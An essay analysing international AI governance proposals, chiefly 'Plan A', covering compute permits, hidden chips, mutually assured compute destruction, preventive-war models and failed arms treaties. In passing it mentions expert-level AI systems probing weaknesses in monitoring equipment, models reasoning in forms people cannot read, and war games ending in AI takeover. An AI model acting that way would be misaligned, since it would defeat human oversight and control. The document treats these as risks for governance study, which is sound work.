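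Somebody has to decide when the ceiling rises, and a critic of the AI Futures Project plan objects that the deal has no procedures for making decisions. Kokotajlo imagines each country regulating its own companies and pressuring the others when it disagrees. In his example, a Chinese company develops AI that learns continuously on the job, which might break existing safety methods. If the Chinese regulator allows it, the United States can complain or impose tariffs, and would destroy compute only if it considered the danger extreme.

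A system like this favours the country with the more lenient regulator. One commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion imagines India's regulator approving a new training dataset that makes models subtly smarter. Before American officials act on complaints, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the idea, and nobody considers it worth a diplomatic fight. The commenter doubts that such a system could slow progress more than twofold and thinks governments would be much better at controlling chips and factories, which are physical objects. The example is hypothetical, but its point about slow regulators is convincing. A democracy whose courts and press expose violations might also find it harder to bend the rules than China would.

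The plan also uses tradable permits for compute to limit economic growth to one doubling a year. If every country grew at that limit, the relative sizes of their economies would stay the same. But the permits would first have to be allocated. American output is roughly one and a half times China's at market prices, while China has four times as many people. Allocating permits by output would therefore favour the United States, and allocating them by population would favour China and India.

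Other countries would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and part of the new wealth in return for following the rules. Offering these benefits seems necessary, although Astral Codex Ten calls it just a nice gesture. China and the United States can't make advanced chips in large numbers without Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. All four are democracies and could demand a lot for their cooperation, which would help the democratic side keep some of what the United States loses.

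### Hidden chips

Verification would never find every chip. The plan estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips through factory and customer records, and could then move them to data centres that both countries monitor. Astral Codex Ten describes a worst case for the other 1.5%, in which a government gathers all its hidden chips in one secret military project. The plan estimates that this project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which is one reason it calls for the programme to finish by about 2040.

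Under Plan A, hidden chips become less important over time. A stock equal to 1.5% of the world's compute in 2030 would be 0.015% in 2033 and 0.00015% in 2040, if nobody diverted new chips. A secret project using those chips could still learn from published research. In a complete halt, the legal projects would make no progress, so the same hidden chips would become more dangerous each year.

Kokotajlo argues convincingly that anyone who thinks even this much compute is dangerous should be even more worried about the present race. If a secret project could reach superintelligence in two years with so few chips, the largest open projects could do it within months. This doesn't make hidden chips safe, but it means they aren't simply a reason to prefer racing.

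It isn't obvious which country would gain more from cheating. If each hid the same fraction of its chips, the United States would have ten times as many hidden chips as China. But smuggling has left China with chips that its own government may be unable to find. Kokotajlo worries that this could ruin a deal both sides wanted, because Beijing couldn't prove that the missing chips weren't in a secret project. He would therefore either enforce American export controls properly or repeal them. Enforcing them is clearly better for democracies' relative power, since it also preserves their lead before a deal.

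### The threat to destroy compute

The extra compute creates a new danger if the deal collapses. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion goes about five times as fast for every tenfold increase in compute. If n is the number of tenfold increases, then

time needed = original time / 5ⁿ

Compute grows 100-fold by 2033, so an intelligence explosion that would have lasted a year takes about two weeks. By 2040 it has grown 10,000-fold, and the explosion takes about 14 hours. Davidson compares the accumulated compute to dry tinder around a fire. Researchers would also have published methods that the programme had banned as too dangerous, and a country that left the deal could start using them all at once.

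How much this matters depends on how dangerous a race would have been without the deal. If that race already had a 99% chance of ending in extinction, a faster one couldn't make things much worse. If the risk was only 10%, because a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, a failed Plan A could raise it much further.

To deal with this, the plan lets each country destroy the compute that the other has built since the deal began. The authors call the arrangement mutually assured compute destruction. There are two ways to do it, and the plan uses both:

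- New American chips stop working unless they keep receiving coded messages from China, and new Chinese chips depend on messages from the United States.
- The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, near China, and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal collapses, the nearby rival can seize them, and the staff would probably wreck the chips first.

The data centres are placed abroad to avoid missile strikes on American or Chinese soil. Each country also keeps a separate stock of compute, known as cold storage, that its rival can't destroy. These stocks match the original shares of 80%, 8% and 12%, so destroying everything else would restore that ratio.

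Davidson doubts that this would work. Inspectors would have to detect cheating within hours or days, possibly while millions of expert-level AI systems searched for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. The cheating country could also copy its models elsewhere before it lost its data centres. To make cheating easier to detect, Kokotajlo proposes publishing the data centres' activity in real time, so that rival companies and governments can check it. This would help a lot against careless developers, but less against a government that falsified the records.

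Davidson worries most that neither government would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation deters a nuclear attack, but here it would deter a government from punishing a cheater, because its rival would destroy its data centres in return. A government would go ahead only if

chance of disaster × badness of disaster > cost of losing the compute

Suppose whoever enforces the programme's rules considers the economic loss from acting against a violation 5% as bad as the disaster they want to prevent. They would act if they thought the chance of disaster was above 5%. If AI later ran most of the economy and the loss became 20% as bad, the chance would have to be above 20%. So the longer the programme lasts, the more risk a country can create by breaking the rules before anyone acts against it.

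In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo agrees that the costs of destroying compute would be huge and says they should be, because otherwise governments might destroy each other's compute over a trade dispute. He concedes that governments might fail to act against a project that would probably turn out fine but might not. Even then, he thinks the world would be safer than in today's race, because researchers would have had several years to study the risks. This is a reasonable defence of the plan as a way to prevent loss of control, but it doesn't help much with the balance of power, since a country that expected its rival to hesitate could still break the deal and try to win.

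The threat to destroy both countries' new compute also works better for the United States than for China. If the United States cheated in 2040 and China carried out the threat, China would go from having 57% as much compute as the United States to 10%. If China cheated and the United States carried it out, the American position would improve by the same amount. Beijing would therefore have more reason to hesitate before acting, and it might fear that Washington would use a minor violation as an excuse to act.

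Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the threat without human approval. This would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies.

### What each side has if the deal collapses

If nobody destroys anything, China enters the new race with more than half of America's compute, the same algorithms and far more factories. Davidson considers it very plausible that China would end up dominant. But an early collapse would harm the American position much less than a late one. If the compute shares changed steadily, the United States would still have almost six times China's compute after three years and about four times after five.

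Destroying the new data centres would restore the tenfold American advantage in compute, but China would keep what it had learned, including up-to-date algorithms and most likely the best chip technology. Unless both sides also destroyed chip factories and robots, the country with more industry, probably China, could rebuild first. Plan A therefore keeps AI-driven industry in zones where the rival can destroy it too. Davidson points out that carrying out the threat would then mean losing most of the physical economy. He finds it hard to believe that governments would do this, given that Nvidia's lobbying was enough to weaken American controls on chip exports.

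Plan A puts the chance that the agreement fails or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. If half of those cases led to a race in which nobody had destroyed the new compute, the chance of such a race would be about 24%. China would not win all of these races, but they are likely enough that the terms on which the agreement would collapse deserve as much attention as the terms of the deal itself.

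### Terms that both governments could accept

Any change that protects the United States if the deal collapses makes the deal less attractive to China. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that this leaves little or nothing to agree on. Plan A appeals to Beijing because it gives China algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington would probably refuse it for the same reason. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better verification can't solve this, because the problem is how the two sides divide the benefits.

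A calculation with invented numbers shows when he would be right. Future influence over the world is a prize worth 1, and a race has a 30% chance of destroying it. If the United States would win 80% of the races that don't destroy the prize, racing is worth 0.56 to the United States and 0.14 to China. A deal with a 10% chance of destroying the prize is worth 0.90 to the two countries together. Both gain from the deal as long as the United States gets between 62% and 84% of the influence. The 2040 shares in Plan A give the United States 64% of the two countries' combined compute, just above the minimum, although compute is only a rough measure of influence.

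If Beijing believes it has an even chance of winning a race, racing is worth 0.35 to China. The two countries together then need at least 0.91 to accept a deal, which is more than the deal can provide. A deal also offers no gain if neither government believes that a race is dangerous.

Chinese leaders' present beliefs seem to support Friedman. Kokotajlo himself says that they probably don't take loss of control very seriously and expect to prevail in the long run. He hopes that more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face will change their minds about the danger, and that the American lead in compute will convince them that they can't win. He doesn't insist on Plan A's exact terms, and expects the two governments to trade concessions until both can accept the result. The authors give something like the plan a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

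Friedman has other objections that better terms might not solve. The Party may understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that it fully controls, since inspections and published research would expose military secrets. In America, companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending and the Senate has to consent to treaties. He thinks Plan A assumes that America can direct industry like China and that China can be as open as America. He also warns that data centres built to be easy to destroy could tempt someone to strike or seize them in a crisis.

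He would start with narrower obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side can withdraw. This would shift power more slowly than Plan A, and a failure would do less damage. However, limited inspections of civilian data centres couldn't stop a secret race, so they could begin a long transition but not sustain it by themselves. Kokotajlo has moved some way in this direction and now thinks the United States should probably regulate its own companies first, then ask China to do the same.

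### Other designs

| Design | Each year of delay | If the deal collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | China and third countries gain compute and algorithms | China is much stronger than before the deal, unless both sides destroy the new compute |
| Plan A with fixed compute shares | China gains algorithms only | The United States has ten times China's compute, but the race is very fast |
| Better software, no new compute | China gains whatever software leaks or the deal makes public | The United States has ten times China's compute, and the race is slower |
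| Halt, with existing chips under guard | AI changes little, while China gains in industry | The race resumes near its old starting point, with the United States ahead |
| Halt, with the chip industry dismantled | The same | Both sides spend years rebuilding, and the American lead in chips is largely gone |

With fixed shares, both countries could add compute as long as they kept the original ratio. This would prevent most of the American loss. It would also make the threat of destruction fairer, because carrying it out would leave the ratio unchanged. China would have less reason to hesitate, and the United States would have less reason to look for an excuse. Beijing would probably reject a ratio of 10 to 1, but 4 to 1 would more than double China's share and might be a workable compromise. By the rule of thumb, a 4 to 1 ratio would give the United States a lead of at most six and a half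 months, close to its current lead.

Davidson would ban new data centres and chip factories at first, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal collapsed, nobody would have a huge stock of new chips, and building one would take years. The United States would keep its advantage in compute. Davidson also argues that this approach leaves more options open, because governments could allow more chips later, whereas undoing a chip build-up would mean destroying valuable factories.

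Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but gives several reasons for preferring hardware. Nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and new methods are more likely than bigger models to break existing safety techniques. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words people can check, while more efficient designs might reason in a form nobody can read. With ten times the compute, developers could afford to keep using the safer, less efficient kind. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware, although Davidson thinks developers could reduce this by choosing methods that work only with very large amounts of compute.

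The software approach is better than Plan A for someone who worries mainly about Chinese dominance, because it gives China less each year and much less if the programme collapses. The choice is closer for someone who worries mainly about loss of control, and neither Davidson nor Kokotajlo claims to be sure. The software approach also gives Washington less to offer Beijing, so the United States might have to offer something else, such as looser export controls on older chips.

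The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, wants to stop the development of more powerful AI. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft international agreement that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training. People could keep using existing AI.

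thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes MIRI's president, Nate Soares, who doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects people working with AI on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend, to reach wrong answers and press on regardless. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to halt. The authors of Plan A are sympathetic to a halt but expect it to be unstable. They think a programme that keeps moving and pays people a share of the gains is more likely to last.

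A halt would keep the American lead in chips, and if the race resumed, it would be slower than after a failed Plan A. The halt would affect the balance mostly through ordinary economic and military trends. Over a decade, China might gain 10% to 34% on the United States economically, as estimated earlier, and would continue to outbuild it in ships and drones. Democracies could probably tolerate ten years of this. The risk grows if the halt lasts several decades, as many of its supporters hope, because hidden projects would slowly improve and China's industrial gains could accumulate.

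A commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion suggests going further and destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories use. Rebuilding might take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate a new deal if the old one failed. A Plan A author replies that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be more dangerous if nobody else had many. The commenter thinks spies would probably find such a project, and points out that its chips would wear out after about five years.

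Dismantling the advanced chip industry would also destroy the most important industrial advantage that the United States and its allies have over China, while leaving Chinese shipyards, power plants and drone factories untouched. Democracies would still have the engineers who know how to make the chips, unless the agreement dispersed them too, as the commenter proposes. If the deal then collapsed, the two sides would compete to rebuild the industry from scratch, and China is very good at building industries.

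## When an expected power shift leads to war or a broken treaty

Any joint programme that lasts ten years will change the balance of power, and the side that is losing power can foresee the change. It could leave the programme while it is still ahead, or it could attack. Political scientists call a war preventive if the state that starts it expects to be weaker later. A long transition gives the balance more time to shift, but the risk of preventive war depends more on how fast the balance shifts than on how far.

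### Why promises don't solve the problem

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is nearly always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why rational states sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to mislead the other about them. Another is a commitment problem. No court or police force can hold states to their promises, so even governments that understand each other perfectly can fail to settle if one will later have a reason to break the agreement.

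A rising state would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength, and a declining state would gladly accept. But Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both know the promise would be worthless once the rising state is dominant, so the declining state may fight a preventive war while it still can. Fearon thinks this motive is more common than wanting the advantage of striking first. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every great-power war from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

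Superintelligence could make the commitment problem much worse. Other countries can usually punish a state that breaks a treaty, for example by cutting trade, but they couldn't punish one with a decisive strategic advantage. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50% chance that a country would gain such an advantage by developing superintelligence alone. This is a personal estimate, but the argument holds as long as a rival takes the possibility seriously. The essay adds that rivals might welcome another country's superintelligence if they could be sure of sharing the benefits and keeping their independence.

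### How fast a shift has to be

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power can make war rational even when neither side is mistaken about anything. Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 each year, and each values a benefit next year at d times the same benefit now. If they fought today, the rising state would win with probability p. From next year on, that probability will be p + s. War permanently destroys a share c of the prize and gives the winner the rest.

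A prize of 1 every year is worth 1 / (1 − d) today, so a declining state that fights now can expect

(1 − p)(1 − c) / (1 − d)

If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole prize. From next year the rising state will accept no less than it could win by fighting, which is (p + s)(1 − c) a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + d × [1 − (p + s)(1 − c)] / (1 − d)

Fighting is better than waiting when

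d × s > c / (1 − c) + (1 − d) × p

With d = 0.9, c = 0.2 and p = 0.4, s has to be more than about 32 percentage points, so a 30-point shift in a single year is slightly too small.

This is the most peaceful version of the model, because the declining state keeps everything that the two sides save by not fighting. In practice the rising state might use its new strength to take those savings, and offer only what the declining state could expect from a war. The condition then becomes

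d × s > (1 − d) × [1 / (1 − c) − (1 − p)]

and the threshold falls to about 7 points. The table shows what each choice is worth to the declining state, where 1 is the whole prize for one year.

| Choice | 3-point shift | 30-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Wait, and keep the savings from peace | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Wait, and lose the savings to the rising state | 5.1 | 3.2 |

Real negotiations would probably fall somewhere between the two versions, so a 30-point shift in one year is dangerous and a 3-point shift is much less so. A shift of 3 points a year still adds up to 30 points after ten years, but it is safer because the rising state can compensate its rival for each small loss as it happens. To make up for a sudden large loss, the rising state would have to keep compensating its rival for years after it no longer needed to.

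The thresholds depend heavily on how destructive war is and how patient the states are. If war destroyed half of the prize, as a nuclear war easily could, no shift would be large enough to cause war in Powell's version, and it would take a shift of about 16 points in the harsher one. Greater patience lowers the thresholds. With d = 0.97, the threshold in the harsher version is only 2 points, so even a shift of 3 points a year could lead to war.

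The model also simplifies by treating each state as a single decision-maker that knows the other's strength and can see the shift coming, and by assuming that one war settles the matter forever. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War as weak but rising powers, although in this model a rising state should want peace. The United States also did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, although it knew that its nuclear monopoly wouldn't last. The model is better at showing what makes preventive war more tempting than at predicting when one will happen.

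### Which side would be declining

In a race, the side that expects its rival to reach superintelligence first has more to fear, and at present that is probably China. If an intelligence explosion raised America's chance of winning a war by 30 percentage points within a year, Chinese leaders would face the dangerous case in the table.

Under Plan A, the United States would be the declining state. Its share of the two countries' combined compute would fall from 91% to 64% in about ten years, or 2.7 points a year. If each side's chance of winning matched its share of compute, which is a crude assumption, this yearly shift would be well below Powell's threshold of about 29 points for a rising state that starts at 9%. It would also be below the harsher threshold of just under 4 points, but with less room for error. A joint programme therefore replaces a possibly sudden Chinese loss of relative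 power with a gradual American one, which should make preventive war less likely while the programme lasts.

In a collapse, however, a government that suspected its rival of starting an intelligence explosion would fear a power shift far above any of these thresholds, because so much more compute would be in place. It might then act on weak evidence and carry out the threat to destroy compute.

A state can also respond in ways that are less destructive than a full war. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. A government could sabotage a rival's data centres, or leave the treaty and race. If it thought either would destroy only 5% of the prize, Powell's threshold would fall from 32 points to 10. A broken treaty is therefore much more likely than a great-power war, though a limited attack could still escalate into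 one.

Mistakes about strength add to the danger. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show which algorithms it runs. Rendall and colleagues warn that two countries could both expect to win because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, and that one of them might already have been hacked without knowing it. Inspections under a joint programme would reduce this uncertainty. They could also backfire if they revealed that a rival was further ahead than anyone had thought, but that surprise would probably be worse during a crisis.

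### Whether a slow shift is really safer

A slower shift gives the two countries more years in which a crisis, over Taiwan for example, could escalate into war. Suppose a fast transition takes two years, with a 2% chance of war each year, or about 4% in total. A ten-year transition would be equally safe only if the yearly risk fell to about 0.4%. This is a serious objection to going slow, but the calculation assumes that a fast transition ends the rivalry. If it leaves two hostile countries with superintelligence, they will still face the other eight years of crises, with more dangerous weapons.

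Years of military competition can also create a motive for war by themselves. In 1953 President Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union but worried about paying to do so indefinitely. In a letter that Powell quotes, he wrote that the cost could "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Powell concludes more generally that a state may attack if permanent deterrence would cost more than trying to remove the threat. Eisenhower's fears did not come true in four decades of the Cold War, and a joint programme could reduce the cost by limiting the most expensive part of the competition. But this motive could grow during a slow transition with an unlimited arms race.

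Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue in *Danger Zone* (2022) that the most dangerous state is often a "peaking power", one that has risen quickly and now sees its growth slowing and its rivals uniting against it. Such a state is strong enough to attack and has a reason not to wait. Their main examples are Germany in 1914, whose generals feared Russia's growing army and railways, and Japan in 1941. They expect China to be most dangerous in the 2020s, as its economy slows and its population ages.

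Across the wider record, declining powers have usually not turned aggressive. In 2011, Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent examined 18 cases since 1870 of great powers in relative decline and found that between 11 and 15 of those states responded by cutting back their commitments. Britain gave way to the United States in several disputes around 1900, and the Soviet Union let go of Eastern Europe in 1989. Not all of these states had recently been rising fast, so this finding and the previous one could both be right.

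In another of Powell's models, a faction in power may choose war because victory would help it stay in power. Suppose a ruler has a 50% chance of keeping power in peacetime and a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize, and that losing power would leave his faction with a tenth of the country's resources. If victory would raise his chance of keeping power above about 76%, he prefers war to any deal the other side would accept. A secure ruler has less to gain this way, and Xi Jinping currently looks fairly secure.

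The peaking-power argument favours a slow transition over a fast one. Chinese leaders would have most reason to act soon if they expected American AI to leave them permanently behind within a year or two. Taiwan would be an even more tempting target in that case, because it makes most of the world's advanced chips and a war there would badly hurt American AI. Under a joint programme, China's compute would grow, and ageing would weaken the country only gradually. A slowdown by democracies alone would also ease Chinese leaders' fear for a while. If it made Americans fear decline instead, they could speed up again, and would lose much less by doing so than by going to war.

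### Three treaties that failed

Governments have tried to fix a balance of power by treaty. Three of the best-known attempts failed, but a power shift was not the main cause of every failure.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. Many Japanese naval officers had demanded at least 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. The chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the lower figure because he thought a building race would leave Japan much further behind. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific.

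In 1930 another treaty extended the limits to smaller warships. A nationalist shot the Japanese prime minister a few months later, and officers who opposed the treaties gained control of the navy. In December 1934, after the other powers refused to grant it naval equality, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would withdraw from the earlier treaty.

Japan's power relative to the United States had not outgrown the 5:3 naval ratio. American industry was still far larger, and because the United States had built fewer ships than the treaty allowed, the actual balance was better for Japan than 5:3. Japan left the treaty mostly because it resented a permanently inferior rank, its army was expanding in China, and civilian control had collapsed. Fear of decline had some influence, since Congress had voted in 1934 to build up to the treaty limits.

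A power shift played a much larger part in Japan's later attack. In 1940 Congress approved a huge expansion of the US navy, and Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. Katō had been right that Japan would fall further behind without naval limits. This expected decline, together with the American oil embargo, helps explain why Japan attacked when it did. It also makes Japan a less convincing example of a rising state at war than Monteiro and Debs suggest.

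The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's sites. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in August 2019 it left the treaty.

China had never joined the treaty. In 2017 the commander of American forces in the Pacific told Congress that about 95% of China's missile force would violate the treaty if it applied to China. Russia had also complained, as early as 2007, that its neighbours were building missiles of the kind the treaty banned. The Russian violation was the immediate reason for the American exit, and it might have ended the treaty anyway. But as power shifted towards China, a treaty that didn't bind China became less valuable to Washington, which weakened the case for saving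 it.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two countries stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, blaming American support for Ukraine, though Russia said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

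A shift in nuclear strength between the two parties did little to cause this, since the treaty kept them roughly equal. The war in Ukraine destroyed the political relationship that inspections depended on. China's growing arsenal also made renewal harder, because many American officials wanted either limits on China's weapons or more American ones, and Beijing refused to negotiate while it had far fewer warheads than the United States and Russia.

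Expected or actual power shifts therefore made all three treaties harder to save, but a shift was clearly among the main reasons for leaving only in the INF case, and even there cheating mattered more. Domestic politics and wars elsewhere did more damage than power shifts. This is mildly encouraging for a programme that moves the balance slowly. It also suggests that American and Chinese negotiators should worry about third countries, which would hold 45% of the world's compute under Plan A.

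### Ratios that can change

A fixed ratio gives the rising side a growing reason to leave the treaty. The parties could instead agree in advance to revise each country's share of compute every year or two, within narrow limits. Revising naval ratios this way would have addressed Japan's complaint about permanent inferiority, though no ratio acceptable to Washington would have satisfied the Japanese officers who wanted full equality.

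Revising a treaty carries its own danger when states are bargaining over a source of power. A country that gives up compute today is weaker in next year's negotiations and may have to give up more. Powell cites Czechoslovakia in 1938, where a territorial concession also changed the military balance. In Fearon's later work on this problem, small concessions that shift the balance smoothly do not cause war. A concession that shifts it suddenly can, but by Powell's calculation the shift has to be at least c / (1 − c), where c is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, that is 25 percentage points. A joint programme should therefore transfer compute in small steps and avoid releasing several years of secret algorithms in one day.

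A treaty between two countries also needs a rule for countries outside it. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 had an "escalator clause" that let its members build more ships if an outsider's new ships threatened them. A similar clause in the INF Treaty could have allowed a limited number of missiles in Asia without ending the ban in Europe. In an AI agreement, such a clause could let both countries add compute if an outsider passed an agreed limit. It would need to cap these increases, or one uncooperative country could restart the race.

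### Leaving in stages

The Washington treaty required two years' notice of withdrawal, the INF Treaty six months and New START three months. Notice gives the other side time to prepare, which makes the shift less sudden. Japan's withdrawal notice only partly achieved this, because Japan secretly began designing the giant Yamato-class battleships before it was free to build them.

Even two years' notice of leaving an AI treaty would be useless if the departing country could start an intelligence explosion on the first day. Inspectors would have to stay throughout the notice period, and physical locks would have to keep most of the new chips within the old limits. The country could then regain full use of its chips in steps, perhaps a tenth every three months. A 30-point shift spread over those ten steps would be about 12 points a year, still above the harsher threshold in the model but far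 below Powell's. The parties could choose a slower schedule, but it would be harder to enforce.

The main weakness of exit rules is that a party can ignore them. New START had rules for withdrawal but none that allowed suspension, and Putin suspended Russia's participation anyway. Exit rules work only if breaking them is physically difficult or immediately harms the party that breaks them.

### Assurances between rivals

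Countries could also promise not to use a future advantage to destroy each other's independence. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might make such a promise believable. They identify two obstacles. A consequence that seems serious today, such as a damaged reputation, may seem trivial to a state with a decisive advantage. Intentions can also change, because new leaders take over or the same leaders are tempted by their new power.

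In this model, a promise restrains an aggressive state only if the state would lose at least as much by breaking it as it could gain from dominance. Spending money merely to prove good intentions doesn't help, because an aggressive government would do the same. It has even more to gain than a peaceful one from not being attacked before it is ready.

Some of the measures they discuss are modest. The United States could give Congress more control over decisions to strike first, including covert operations, or instruct government AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. A president could still reverse many of these steps, and rivals would struggle to verify a secret military system's instructions.

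They call three stronger measures speculative:

- An escrow would put valuable assets in another country's hands. The United States could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if it broke its promise.
- An "active shield" is a weapon built so that it can only respond to an attack. It is hard to make a weapon that can reliably tell who attacked first, but easier to make one that shuts down if it enters a rival's airspace.
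- Automatic degradation would disable some of a country's own data centres or weapons if there were good evidence that it had struck first.

Escrow is the easiest arrangement to imagine in a joint programme, since Plan A already puts data centres near the rival's territory. But a state with a decisive advantage might be able to take its assets back by force. Automatic penalties have a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which shows that even an automatic penalty can depend on other governments to carry it out.

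Patell and Guest discuss promises the United States could make alone and leave two-sided versions to future research. A treaty has an advantage over one-sided promises because China could accept matching restrictions and inspectors could check that both sides complied, so neither would have to weaken itself first and hope the other followed.

Patell and Guest stress that rivals will be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, so even partial reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack. In the harsher version of the war model, a 30-point shift no longer justifies war if the declining state sees less than about a 24% chance that its rival would exploit it. That threshold still asks for a lot of trust between Washington and Beijing. With a 10-point shift, the same state could tolerate a chance of about 72%, so weak assurances are far more useful when the shift is slower.

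## A worked judgement with numbers

A shift in power is a reason to hurry only if it does more harm than the extra safety does good. The formula L + r × A + w × W puts both on one scale. L, A and W are the percentage chances of loss of control, authoritarian dominance and great-power war, and r and w are how bad dominance and war are compared with loss of control. Here w is 0.3, so a 10% chance of war counts as much as a 3% chance of loss of control. The inputs below are illustrative guesses, because nobody can measure them.

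### Four paths compared

| Path | L | A | W | Total at r = 0.5 | Total at r = 1 | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast race | 25 | 10 | 5 | 31.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Democracies-only slowdown, longer than the lead | 20 | 25 | 5 | 34.0 | 46.5 | 0.33 |
| Joint programme that keeps compute ratios | 12 | 11 | 4 | 18.7 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Joint programme that equalises them | 12 | 18 | 4 | 22.2 | 31.2 | 1.7 |

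The break-even r is the value at which a path is as bad as the fast race. For anyone with a higher r, racing is better. The equalising programme, for example, lowers L by 13 points and W by 1, which is a gain of 13.3, but raises A by 8. Its break-even r is therefore 13.3 divided by 8, or about 1.7.

The democracies-only slowdown lowers L by only 5 points, because Chinese companies keep going, and raises A by 15. That makes it worse than racing for anyone who thinks authoritarian dominance is more than a third as bad as loss of control (r above 1/3). An average r somewhat below 1 seemed reasonable earlier, so most people should reject this slowdown.

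The break-even r is different for a slowdown that ends before the lead runs out. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo suggests requiring American companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. Research and training may take about half of their compute today. He guesses that the change would slow progress by 25% to 50% and help China catch up only a little. If this slowdown lowered L from 25 to 22 and raised A from 10 to 12, the break-even r would be 1.5.

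The equalising programme is worse than the race only for someone who considers authoritarian dominance at least 1.7 times as bad as loss of control. Some people may think that about permanent rule by a single dictator, but A also includes milder and temporary outcomes.

The programme that keeps compute ratios fixed is even better than the equalising programme at any r above zero, but Beijing is less likely to accept it. At r = 0.5, it saves 12.8 points compared with the race, while the equalising programme saves 9.3. If a refusal meant going back to the race, Washington should hold out for fixed ratios as long as its chance of getting them was at least 73% of its chance of getting the equalising deal. At r = 1, that threshold falls to 43%.

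Slowing down alone for longer than the lead, in the hope that China will join, is risky. If the outcome is either the equalising programme or the democracies-only slowdown in the table, this gamble beats racing at r = 0.5 only when China's chance of joining is above 21%, and at r = 1 only when it is above 65%. Plan A puts the chance of something like its plan at 5% to 20%. American restraint might raise that chance, but a slowdown within the lead would also show restraint, at much less risk.

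War makes little difference to these results. If ten years of crises raised W to 10 in the equalising programme, its break-even r would fall only from 1.7 to 1.4.

### Published estimates

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to work out the odds that AI kills everyone. Published figures for L are therefore informed guesses too. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not in a race. If L is 50 in the race and the other inputs are unchanged, the break-even r of the equalising programme rises to 4.8. So someone who shares his view of the danger can fear Chinese dominance a great deal and still prefer the programme.

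He puts the chance of "total catastrophe" under Plan A at about 15%, and says other people give different answers. He doesn't divide the figure by cause. If nearly all of it is loss of control, it is close to the 12 in the table. If it also includes Chinese dominance, an L of 12 would leave only 3 points for everything else, so A would have to be far below 18. The programme would then have a lower A than the race and would be the better option at any r.

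Kokotajlo's group has also run about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Around ten began with both governments wanting a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average than the rest. But roughly two of them ended in AI takeover. In those games, governments restricted compute without checking how companies used it, safety research made little progress, and a new administration then lifted the limits. Kokotajlo recalls another game in which safety researchers succeeded, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Ten games with invented rules can't establish a probability, but they show that a programme can fail on either L or A.

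Estimates of A are harder to find. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) ran the closest survey, reported in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. In October 2023 they asked roughly 120 machine-learning researchers and 400 American voters to rate 18 risks over the next decade or two. One was that an advantage in AI would create "a global power imbalance that favors authoritarianism", and another was that an AI arms race would lead to fighting between American and Chinese forces. Voters generally rated the risks as more likely than researchers did.

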